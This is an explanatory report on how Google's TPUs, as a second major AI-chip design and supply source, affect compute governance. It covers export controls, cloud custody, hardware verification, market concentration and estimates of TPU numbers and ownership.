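# How Google's TPUs, as a Second Source of Advanced AI Chips, Change Compute Governance

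## Background: governing AI through chips, and what a TPU is

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling, monitoring or conditioning access to the chips and data centers it needs. The relevant chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, an American company, and most proposals for compute governance assumed that Nvidia would keep designing nearly all accelerators. Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It has used TPUs in its data centers since the mid-2010s and rented them to outside customers since 2018, and in 2026 it began delivering them to customers' own data centers. Governments that want to govern AI through chips therefore have to deal with a second large designer, and it is unclear whether that makes their job easier or harder.

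### Why chips are a handle

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone who has a copy of the data or algorithms can make another, but computing power comes from physical chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues built the standard case for compute governance on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They name four properties that make chips easier to govern than data or algorithms.

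Chips are detectable, at least in the quantities that matter. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a leading AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of accelerators, drew dozens of megawatts, and occupied a building that could cover several football fields. Sites have grown since. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) puts the TPU capacity planned for the AI company Anthropic at more than a gigawatt. Such sites are hard to hide, though a determined state might build one underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a site does not reveal which models run there.

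Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has them can stop others from using them. A developer without chips must rent time on someone else's, and the holder can end that access by disconnecting the chips from the network. A chip that is busy with one job is also unavailable for another. By contrast, any number of people can use a published algorithm at once, and no one can shut them out.

Chips are also quantifiable. Officials can count them, and each has a measurable speed, memory and communication bandwidth, so a rule can set a numerical threshold, as US export controls do.

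Finally, chips come from a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data center GPU design at over 90 percent, but that figure excludes TPUs, which are not GPUs. They also warn that the supply chain could change in ways that affect how governable chips are. TPUs make chip design less concentrated, but not manufacturing. Google's design partners for the eighth generation are Broadcom and MediaTek, and TSMC fabricates it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*.

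Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties let governments see who is developing powerful AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules. The approach has limits, whoever supplies the chips. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power that a given capability requires, and some risky models may be small. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took about a hundredth of the training computation of models like GPT-4. Rules strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would catch many harmless ones. Whoever oversees a society's computing power could also leak commercial secrets or abuse the position.

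### Three points of control

A government can control a chip when a company sells or exports it, when a cloud provider rents it out, or through the hardware itself.

Control at the point of sale means forbidding certain sales or requiring a license for them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The check happens before delivery. Afterward, the seller no longer physically controls the chips, so diversion can occur, meaning the chips are moved to a user or country that is not allowed to have them.

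A customer who rents chips uses them over a network, perhaps from another continent, so no hardware crosses a border. But the cloud provider keeps the chips and can end the service. It can also carry out customer verification, which means checking who a customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it does with the chips. Heim and colleagues point out that even without reading a customer's data, a provider can see how many chips the customer uses, of what type, at what hours and with how much internet traffic. These patterns can hint at what the chips are doing. For example, a cluster that answers users' questions exchanges traffic constantly, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site.

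Control through the hardware is the least developed of these options. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a location check in which a chip answers queries from servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server that sent the query. The chip signs each reply with a secret cryptographic key. A signed statement from hardware about its identity or the software it is running is called an attestation. It is reliable only if the key is protected, because a thief who extracts the key can fake the location. The paper also discusses secure processors that would sit beside an accelerator, save snapshots of its memory and limit which other chips the accelerator can communicate with.

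Most of the mechanisms Scher and Thiergart survey need years of research before they can be used. Physical inspection could begin at once, with inspectors counting the chips in a data center and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centers, because advances in distributed training allow scattered sites to work on one model, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

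### The parts of a TPU system

A TPU is of little use by itself. Developers work with an accelerator stack, which consists of the chip and the network, host computers, compilers and libraries needed to use it at scale.

The core of the chip is the matrix unit. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. A conventional processor fetches values from memory, does a calculation and writes the result back, and accessing memory takes longer than the arithmetic. The matrix unit is a square array of small circuits, 256 on a side in recent generations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that the chip first loads the model's parameters into the array and then streams the data through. Each circuit passes its result directly to the next, with no access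 to memory during the multiplication. This design makes a TPU less flexible than a conventional processor, so it cannot run a word processor, for example.

The links between chips matter as much as the chips. In the main training design, each TPU has a built-in router and six fast links, which connect it to the chips on its left and right, in front and behind, and above and below. Links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side. Sixty-four chips in a 4×4×4 cube fill one rack, and many racks form a pod, a group of TPUs that can work as one machine. A pod of Ironwood, the seventh generation, has 9,216 chips. A pod of TPU 8t, the eighth generation's training chip, has 9,600 (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). By comparison, accelerators on the open market, including Nvidia's, usually come in tightly linked groups of 64 or 72 chips, according to Patel and colleagues.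 Cloud customers usually rent part of a pod, called a slice.

Signals between racks travel as light through optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to send a beam from one fiber into another. Every rack has 96 optical links, and 48 switches connect all the racks in a pod. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets the operator assemble a slice from any idle racks in the pod, adjacent or not, replace a failed rack, and put a new rack to work as soon as its 64 chips are ready. With the third generation, nothing ran until all 1,024 chips and every cable were in place.

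Every four Ironwood chips share a host computer with an ordinary processor, which sends them data and collects the results, so a full pod needs 2,304 hosts. Google's own Axion is the host processor for TPU 8t and its sibling 8i, which is mainly for running finished models. Google chose AMD's Epyc for a later variant, TPU 8tx, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. TPU 8tx is for confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation to hide a customer's data and code even from the machine's operator. On the ordinary cloud service, a customer logs in to a virtual machine on the host and can run any code there with full administrator rights.

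Developers write models for TPUs in a library such as Google's JAX or Meta's more widely used PyTorch. A compiler called XLA then translates the models into instructions for a particular TPU generation. TPUs depend heavily on this compiler, which decides in advance when each piece of data moves between memory and the processing units. Patel and colleagues complained in November 2025 that Google had not released the source code for the TPU version of the compiler, the runtime software that executes programs on the chip, or the software for jobs that span several pods. If they were right, even a customer with its own TPUs would have relied on Google for essential software.

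### What makes the stack mature

Many companies have announced AI chips, but few of these could replace Nvidia's at the largest scale. The argument that TPUs are a mature alternative rests on their long use, the models trained on them, and their outside customers.

Google announced the first TPU in May 2016 and deployed its first TPU for training in 2017. Jouppi and colleagues, who work at Google, show that the basic layout of the 2017 chip survives in Ironwood. This continuity lets programmers reuse much of their earlier work when a new generation arrives. Between the two chips, peak speed per chip rose about fiftyfold, from 46 to 2,307 trillion operations per second in the same 16-bit number format, and the number of chips in a pod grew from 256 to 9,216.

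The models are stronger evidence, because a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks would expose a weak network or an unreliable compiler. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data center, and Jouppi and colleagues report that training made 93 percent of its potential progress despite failures and restarts. According to Patel and colleagues, Google also trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs. Anthropic used TPUs alongside other hardware for its Opus 4.5 model.

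*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, by Google's chief technologist (Vahdat, 2026), reports nearly 100 TPU customers, including leading AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. A lab with hundreds of thousands of chips and a university with a few each count as one customer.

For years, the weak point of TPUs was their software for developers outside Google. Google built its tools for its own engineers and gave PyTorch users weaker support. In April 2026 Gupta and Mugazambi announced a preview of native PyTorch support, which Google's *TorchTPU* describes as a way to move existing programs to TPUs with minimal changes. By October Meta was serving AI models on TPUs through PyTorch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. TPUs are now a realistic option for more developers than they were in 2025.

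### Who holds the chips

Nvidia sells to a wide range of buyers. Many of its processors go through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into complete machines and sell those to data center operators or resellers. Several companies may handle a machine before it reaches its user, and Nvidia may have had no dealings with the company that supplies it to that user.

At first, outside customers could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so the company that designed the chips also owned them, ran them and knew who was paying for them. That is no longer true of every TPU. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google first delivered TPUs to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026, although it still keeps most TPUs for its own use or for rent.

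Control over a chip depends on custody, meaning who physically holds and operates it. The custodian may be neither the chip's owner nor its user. TPUs are now, or soon will be, under four custody arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who holds and operates them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-operated | Google | Google | TPUs that train Gemini or that customers rent through Google Cloud |
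| Partner-operated | Google or a customer | A hosting company | TPUs bought by Anthropic, with Fluidstack on site |
| Customer-owned | The customer | The same customer | TPUs in Meta's data centers |
| Rented out by another cloud company | Depends on the contract | The other cloud company | Oracle's planned TPU service |

Chips that a customer owns but a third party runs count here as partner-operated. For example, according to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic's deal for a million TPUs includes 600,000 that it rents from Google Cloud, which are Google-operated, and 400,000 that it buys as finished racks from Broadcom. Fluidstack installs and maintains the purchased chips, which makes them partner-operated, in data centers that two former cryptocurrency-mining businesses supply. Fluidstack is a neocloud, one of the newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

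In the last and newest arrangement, another cloud company offers TPUs on its own cloud. Oracle plans to do this in 2027 and would be the first of Google's rivals to do so, according to Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*. Chen (2026), in *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*, describes a wider effort by Google to win over cloud companies that Nvidia has backed. The other cloud company, not Google, signs up the customers and would ordinarily check them.

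### The four claimed advantages

The argument that a Google-controlled alternative to Nvidia helps compute governance comes down to four claims.

- The chips stay in known hands and out of China. A TPU that never leaves Google's buildings never enters the chain of server makers and resellers from which a smuggler could buy it.
- The users are easier to verify. A cloud provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can watch how much they use, whereas a chip seller may lose sight of the hardware after delivery.
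- The US government gains a second point of export-control leverage. Google is an American company, so Washington can attach conditions to foreign access to TPUs as well as to Nvidia's chips, and a buyer who turns away from Nvidia may still end up with a supplier under US law.
- Regulators depend less on one vendor's cooperation. If Nvidia resists a safeguard, such as a location check built into the chip, officials can take the proposal to Google, and a working version there would make it harder for Nvidia to argue that the thing cannot be done.

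## Theory: does a second supplier strengthen or weaken control?

If chips are governable partly because few companies supply them, a second supplier should make control harder. Supporters of the TPU claim the opposite. The answer depends mostly on how easily buyers can switch suppliers, and on whether the conditions on buyers are required by law or chosen by a company.

### Why fewer suppliers are easier to govern

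If one company supplies nearly all accelerators, officials have one company to persuade, inspect and penalize. If that company turns a buyer away, the buyer has no comparable alternative. Sastry and colleagues note that entry barriers are high and supply is slow to expand, so a new supplier is unlikely to appear soon.

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each company's percentage share and adds the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate that one company supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. That share alone scores about 7,400, which is equivalent to fewer than one and a half equal-sized suppliers. If one company had 60 percent, another had 20 and many small ones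 shared the rest, the score would be about 4,000, equivalent to two and a half suppliers. US antitrust agencies would still call that market highly concentrated, since their threshold is 1,800. The index measures only how many companies a regulator has to deal with, not how they will behave.

A second supplier gives buyers an alternative when the first imposes conditions, and the threat to switch may be enough to get those conditions relaxed. Patel and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30 percent on its whole fleet of Nvidia chips before it had deployed any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to buy them. A buyer who dislikes an audit or a location check could make the same threat, though a large company has less reason to do so over a mild condition than over a 30 percent discount. Some large buyers can also switch.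 *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Deal with Google* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes Meta's February 2026 agreement to use TPUs as a shift away from dependence on Nvidia alone.

Suppliers might also compete by checking customers less strictly. Checks cost the seller money and sometimes lose it a sale, while most of the benefit goes to the public. A strict company may lose business to a rival, a risk that a monopolist doesn't face. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the same problem among countries. A state could become a "compute haven", like a tax haven, and undercut other countries' rules. Belfield expects other states to respond by refusing to export advanced chips to it. Chip sellers have no comparable group that could punish a lax company, so a government or the manufacturers on which the company depends would have to do it.

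*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that a customer refused by one cloud provider can also split a job among several others, keeping each piece below the size that triggers a report. According to a RAND analysis the paper cites, the training of the language model BLOOM could in theory have passed as 58 separate jobs. Providers would have to share information to notice the split. Google's cloud is one more place to run a piece of the job, although the developer would need software that runs on both kinds of chip.

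### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Nvidia supplies 60 percent of new computing power, Google 20 percent, and other companies the remaining 20 percent. Nvidia alone decides to put a location check in its chips. If buyers of a quarter of its output object and switch to Google, the share of new computing power covered by the check falls from 60 to 45 percent. If a law requires both companies to include the check, coverage rises to 80 percent, and buyers can't avoid the check by switching between them.

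In general, when Nvidia acts alone, coverage is 60 × (1 − *s*) percent, where *s* is the fraction of its business that switches.

| Fraction of Nvidia's business that switches to Google | Coverage if Nvidia acts alone | Google's share, without the check | Coverage if a law binds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| One tenth | 54% | 26% | 80% |
| One quarter | 45% | 35% | 80% |
| One half | 30% | 50% | 80% |

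The last column assumes that no customers switch to the remaining suppliers. If a tenth of Nvidia's and Google's combined business moved to them, the law would cover 72 percent. It would also cover only new chips, so older ones without the check would stay in use for years.

These percentages can make a voluntary scheme look more effective than it is, because smugglers are more likely to switch suppliers than other buyers are. They have a strong reason to rewrite their software for another supplier's chips to escape a location check, while law-abiding companies have little. Nvidia could therefore keep 95 percent of its business under such a condition and still lose most of the customers the condition was meant to catch.

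In the short run, a shortage limits switching. In the example, Google would have to raise its output by 75 percent to absorb a quarter of Nvidia's business. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports that all three makers of the memory these chips need are effectively sold out, and that the shortage is likely to last through 2027. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell the chips that departing buyers would have bought to someone else, so its share, and the coverage of its check, might hardly fall. A seller whose chips are scarce also has less need to attract customers by being lax. But scarcity would not stop every determined evader, because a few evaders need only a small share of Google's output.

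Whether a condition is voluntary or required by law also affects companies' willingness to accept it. A company that acts alone bears the cost of the condition and may lose customers to its rival. A common rule removes the risk of losing customers this way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption limits governance through hardware more than technical feasibility does, and that chipmakers would rather meet one multilateral standard than several national ones. But a company can prefer a single standard and still lobby to make it weak.

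The British think tank Chatham House points out in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that when countries act separately, people tend to evade the rules by exploiting gaps between jurisdictions. If a foreign company supplied the 20 percent of chips that the law doesn't cover in the example, neither Nvidia nor Google could close that gap by cooperating.

### What a regulator gains

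A government can order a company to build a feature into its chips, but it still needs the company's engineers to do the work, and it often needs the company's goodwill to get a law passed. A dominant supplier can withhold both. Vipra and Myers West argue in *Computational Power and AI* (2023) that concentration in computing gives the dominant companies more economic and political power. Akimitsu summarizes the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a company both the money and the motive to acquire political power, which it can then use to protect its market.

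The worked example can also show how a second supplier affects the risk of a veto. Suppose each company has a 50 percent chance of agreeing to a voluntary condition. If a single company has 80 percent of the market, coverage is either 80 percent or zero, and averages 40 percent. Now split that 80 percent between Nvidia and Google as before, and assume that they decide independently and that a company that agrees alone loses a quarter of its business. The four equally likely results are 80 percent coverage if both agree, 45 percent if only Nvidia does, 15 percent if only Google does, and zero if both refuse. Average coverage falls to 35 percent, but the chance of getting none falls from one half to one quarter. A regulator that mainly fears total refusal should therefore prefer two suppliers, while one that needs very high coverage should prefer a single supplier, because splitting the market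 also halves the chance of reaching 80 percent.

Real companies do not decide independently. Nvidia may refuse a rule because Google has not accepted it, in which case the second supplier weakens control, or accept it because Google already has. Both companies want to sell chips, so they may also lobby against a rule together. But Google's interests differ from Nvidia's because it also develops AI models and rents out chips. Some rules that would hurt Nvidia's sales might cost Google little, while others, such as limits on training large models, would affect Google directly and Nvidia only through its customers.

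A second supplier should also make it easier to punish the first. If officials suspend sales of a chip that fails to meet a rule, AI developers can buy the other kind, so the economy loses less and the threat is easier to believe. But easy switching also undermines voluntary conditions, because buyers can avoid Nvidia's own rules by buying from another supplier. If switching is difficult, Nvidia's rules hold, but restricting Nvidia does more economic damage. Supporters of the second-supplier argument therefore cannot assume easy switching when they discuss penalties and difficult switching when they discuss coverage.

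For now, switching is probably too slow to make a full suspension of Nvidia's sales tolerable. In the example, Google would have to quadruple its output to replace Nvidia's. Akimitsu's analysis of scarce inputs helps explain why a shortfall would matter. If an input accounts for a tenth of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about 0.1 percent. But if the input is unavailable, the product can't be made at any price. Shortages of memory and packaging can limit Google's output in this way, however much its customers will pay. A narrower penalty, such as suspending sales of one chip model or sales to one country, would require much less extra output from the replacement supplier.

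The remaining argument for TPUs is that a seller that also operates its chips can enforce conditions after the sale. Ansari rates a cloud provider's power to cut off customers as deployable today, but that power comes from possessing the chips and has little to do with how many companies design them. Microsoft and Amazon can cut off a customer who rents Nvidia chips in their data centers, just as Google can cut off one who rents TPUs. Google is distinctive because it has kept possession of most of its chips, and that advantage shrinks as it delivers more TPUs to other companies' data centers.

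### One foundry and three memory makers

The claim that TPUs give Washington a second point of leverage assumes that Google and Nvidia are separate enough to count as two. They make decisions separately, but both are American companies, so the same export rules can bind them at once. This makes a common rule easier to impose than if one of them were Chinese or European, though it does not give the government a new kind of power. Buying from both companies also does not reduce a foreign government's dependence on American chips.

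They also depend on many of the same manufacturers. An accelerator needs advanced logic, which does the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the logic; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced logic. TSMC also does nearly all of the advanced packaging, using a method called CoWoS, which places logic and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The estimates of who used these components in 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

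| Component | Main manufacturers | Nvidia's share of 2025 supply | Share of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC | 7% | about 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 59% | about 87% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 69% | about 90% |

The table suggests that a shared control would do the least collateral damage if it covered packaging and memory of this kind, because they go almost entirely into AI chips. Phones and personal computers use most of the world's advanced logic, so a broad restriction on logic would hit many products that have nothing to do with AI.

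The United States has already used memory in this way. In December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and, by Epoch AI's account, effectively closed that market. The restriction applied to memory for any chip, so the number of chip designers made no difference. Even so, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers in that month alone, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* finds a jump in memory use outside the four American designers that fits reports of stockpiling before the deadline.

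Packaging may soon be less of a shared chokepoint. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) reports that Google has reserved this Intel capacity for 2028, and that TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines are sold out through 2027. Intel's method, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the base of the package only where chips need to connect. *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) describes Google's adoption of EMIB as confirmed. But Google plans to use a new version, which Intel has not yet shown it can make in volume with few defects. If Intel is late, Google will have to fall back on CoWoS, according to the Chinese-language report *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装* (龙玥 [Long Yue]). Intel is American, so the move would shift some TPU packaging away from TSMC but keep it within the US government's reach.

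Ansari argues that governance through hardware depends on concentrated manufacturing, which may not last because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. On this view, a second American designer does little to weaken control, because control depends on manufacturing rather than design. Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that controls inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them.

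Control over manufacturing cannot replace control over sales, however. TSMC can refuse to make chips for a particular designer, but it cannot tell who will use a finished chip three years later. Because both designers rely on TSMC, an earthquake or a blockade that stopped it would halt production of both Nvidia's chips and TPUs, so having a second designer offers little protection.

### What a treaty would require

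Export controls can be useful even when they miss some chips, because they make evasion harder. Missed chips matter much more in an agreement between rival states to limit AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that inspectors would have to check each side's declared uses and rule out large undeclared ones. To rule these out, inspectors would have to account for all the activity in known data centers and make sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips.

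Baker and colleagues are concerned with the use of thousands of chips for several months. Suppose again that the world has ten million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them. The missing 1 percent would be 100,000 chips, far more than the thousands at issue. Coverage of 80 percent, a good result for a location check, would leave two million chips unaccounted for.

Scher and Thiergart apply similar bookkeeping inside each data center. The operator records what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator must then show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. If the operator of a 10,000-chip site cannot account for 5 percent of a month's work, the gap equals 500 chips running all month. One such gap may be harmless, but many could add up to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore think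 inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

A second chip design makes verification harder in several ways. Baker and colleagues want secure features in every leading chip and a way to compare a scan of the finished silicon with its published design, which inspectors would have to do separately for TPUs. Devices that intercept data passing between chips need software that can interpret it, and a TPU pod's network differs from Nvidia's. Power meters are informative only if inspectors know how much power a given job should use on that hardware. Much of the work on attestation for accelerators concerns Nvidia's H100, so attestation for TPUs is less developed. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections, however, work the same way in any data center.

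Counting the chips also involves more companies. Google's manufacturing partners, not Google, hold the finished chips before delivery, and outsiders have to infer the number of TPUs largely from the revenue of one partner, Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 261,000 to 628,000. That interval spans many times the number of chips that would matter under a treaty. Inspectors with access to factory records could count far more accurately, and because TSMC makes both designs, they could count the silicon for both in one place.

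### What needs measuring

Much of the argument depends on *s*, the fraction of buyers who would switch, which can't be determined by reasoning alone. Price negotiations are a poor guide because every buyer wants a discount, but few want to avoid scrutiny. Better evidence would come from a case in which one supplier imposed a condition and the other did not, with records of which buyers left and why. Without such a case, the cost of moving software and the amount of spare TPU capacity at least give an upper limit on how much business could move quickly.

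The case for Google as an enforcer depends on how many TPUs it still operates, how many other companies hold, and whether Google uses its control over the ones it operates. A million chips in Google's own data centers and a million held by its customers would look identical in a table of market shares, but Google could switch off only the chips in its own data centers.

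## Estimates and company disclosures: who owns TPUs and where they stand

Google does not publish how many TPUs it has, so outsiders estimate the number from its suppliers' accounts. Custody is harder to track because announcements, earnings calls and filings show who has agreed to buy or rent TPUs, but often not who will operate them or where.

### Google's share of the world's AI chips

A simple count of chips would treat an old TPU and a faster new one as equal. Epoch AI therefore converts each chip's computing power into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chips of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. An Ironwood TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million Ironwoods count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.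 The unit ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

By this measure, Google owned more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of these, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, and nearly all the rest were Nvidia chips. Google's TPUs therefore provided about a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

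Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than each of the largest American owners. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world total. A newer analysis, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* dates to October 2026, uses customs records to estimate where chips are, regardless of owner. By its estimate, about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent is in the United States.

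Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese-owned chips includes no TPUs because Epoch AI counts every TPU made through 2025 as Google's, on the grounds that Google only rented them out. The estimate therefore isn't independent evidence that TPUs have stayed out of China.

Epoch AI has given two figures for the share of the world's AI compute owned by the five largest American cloud and internet companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle: "over 60 percent" and "over 70 percent". The higher figure is the current one, and a correction probably explains the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data, the world total was about a million H100-equivalents too high until April 15, 2026, because Epoch AI had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category of owners. The five companies own 14.2 million H100-equivalents, which is 71 percent of the corrected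 total of about 20 million and 68 percent of the uncorrected total of 21 million.

Two other correct figures are easy to confuse with the old one. Epoch AI calculates that the five companies' share was 63 percent in early 2024. The companies also own around 60 percent of Nvidia's chips, and their share of all chips is higher partly because of TPUs.

### How to estimate the number of TPUs

Google buys most of its TPUs from Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts its estimate from the revenue that Broadcom reports as a public company. In its 2025 financial year, Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI chips and networking equipment. Its executives have said that custom accelerators account for about 65 percent of this, or $13 billion. Analysts estimate that Google accounts for around 90 percent of the $13 billion, which puts its spending on TPUs at roughly $12 billion.

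As a check, Google's own accounts show that its capital spending rose by about 75 percent between 2024 and 2025. If its payments to Broadcom, which were $7–7.5 billion in 2024, grew at the same rate, they reached $12–13 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI next estimates what Google pays for one TPU by adding up the costs of the logic, memory, packaging and other parts, then allowing for Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60 percent of the sale price as gross profit, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. On this basis, Google pays about $4,100 for a sixth-generation TPU v6e and about $12,000 for an Ironwood.

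The number of chips is the spending divided by the average price, so it depends heavily on which generations Google bought. Twelve billion dollars would buy 2.9 million v6e chips but only a million Ironwoods. For the mix Google actually bought, Epoch AI estimates roughly 2 million TPUs a year in both 2024 and 2025.

Little public information exists about that mix, and Epoch AI relies largely on conversations with experts. In January 2026 it concluded that Google moves to new generations faster than previously assumed. The revision raised its estimates of TPU computing power by 36 percent and of the number of chips by only 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data. Prices are also uncertain. One semiconductor research firm estimated the price of an Ironwood at $8,000, a third below Epoch AI's figure.

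Epoch AI calculates its ranges by repeating each estimate many times with different plausible inputs and reporting the middle 90 percent of the results. For most chips and periods, the top of the range is about twice the bottom. The ranges cover only the uncertainties included in the model, not unnoticed errors in its assumptions. The January revision was nearly as large as the gap between the limits of 3.1 and 4.5 million, so those limits may be less reliable than they look.

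Delivered chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Assuming a three-month delay, Google was running about 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents.

Production has since accelerated. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. Their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are also more powerful. The quarter's shipments equaled about half the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025, so who holds the new chips will soon matter more than who holds the old ones.

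### What ownership data cannot show

Ownership tables are less precise about control than they look. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies informally, without a legal or financial test. Some data centers have several owners, including developers and outside investors, and a company that owns its chips outright may have pledged them as collateral for a loan. A joint venture, such as Google's with the investment firm Blackstone, is hard to represent in a table that gives each chip one owner.

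The tables also do not identify users. When a developer rents chips, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company. Cloud companies owned virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so a table of owners would list almost none of it under either developer's name. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. It estimates that Google DeepMind, which is part of the largest owner, used about 1.6 million, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million.

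Google says about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to Google Cloud. This half includes capacity for running Google's own Gemini models for business customers, so outside customers running their own software use less than half. Anthropic probably used a modest share of TPUs at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates are that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, and that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used a little over half of that power. The rest, TPUs and Nvidia chips combined, was equivalent to about 650,000 H100s. Even if all of these were TPUs, Anthropic would have been using only about a fifth of the TPUs then in operation. The 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from an OpenAI memo to investors about a competitor, so it is less reliable than a disclosure by Anthropic would be.

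Knowing who uses the chips does not show whether they are used for training or for running finished models. heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* reports that the TPUs will run finished models, while Amazon remains Anthropic's main partner for training. SemiAnalysis describes Anthropic's million TPUs as mainly for training. The reports concern different purchases, so both could be right. A rule that applied only to training would cover very different numbers of chips depending on how Anthropic uses them.

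A company's nationality also does not reliably indicate where its chips are, since the large American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's ownership data omits location. Its separate survey of large data centers records where they are but covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power.

### From rental to sale

The first signs that Google would sell TPUs as well as rent them came from the supply chain. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues noticed large upward revisions to TPU orders for 2026, which they attributed to Google's plans to sell complete systems to outside customers. In early September they named Anthropic as a buyer that wanted at least a million TPUs, and Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal in October.

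The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* estimates that the 400,000 chips Anthropic is buying from Broadcom in finished racks are worth $10 billion. That is $25,000 per chip, about twice what Epoch AI thinks Google pays for an Ironwood chip alone. A finished rack also contains host computers, cabling and cooling equipment, and Anthropic may pay more for the chips than Google does.

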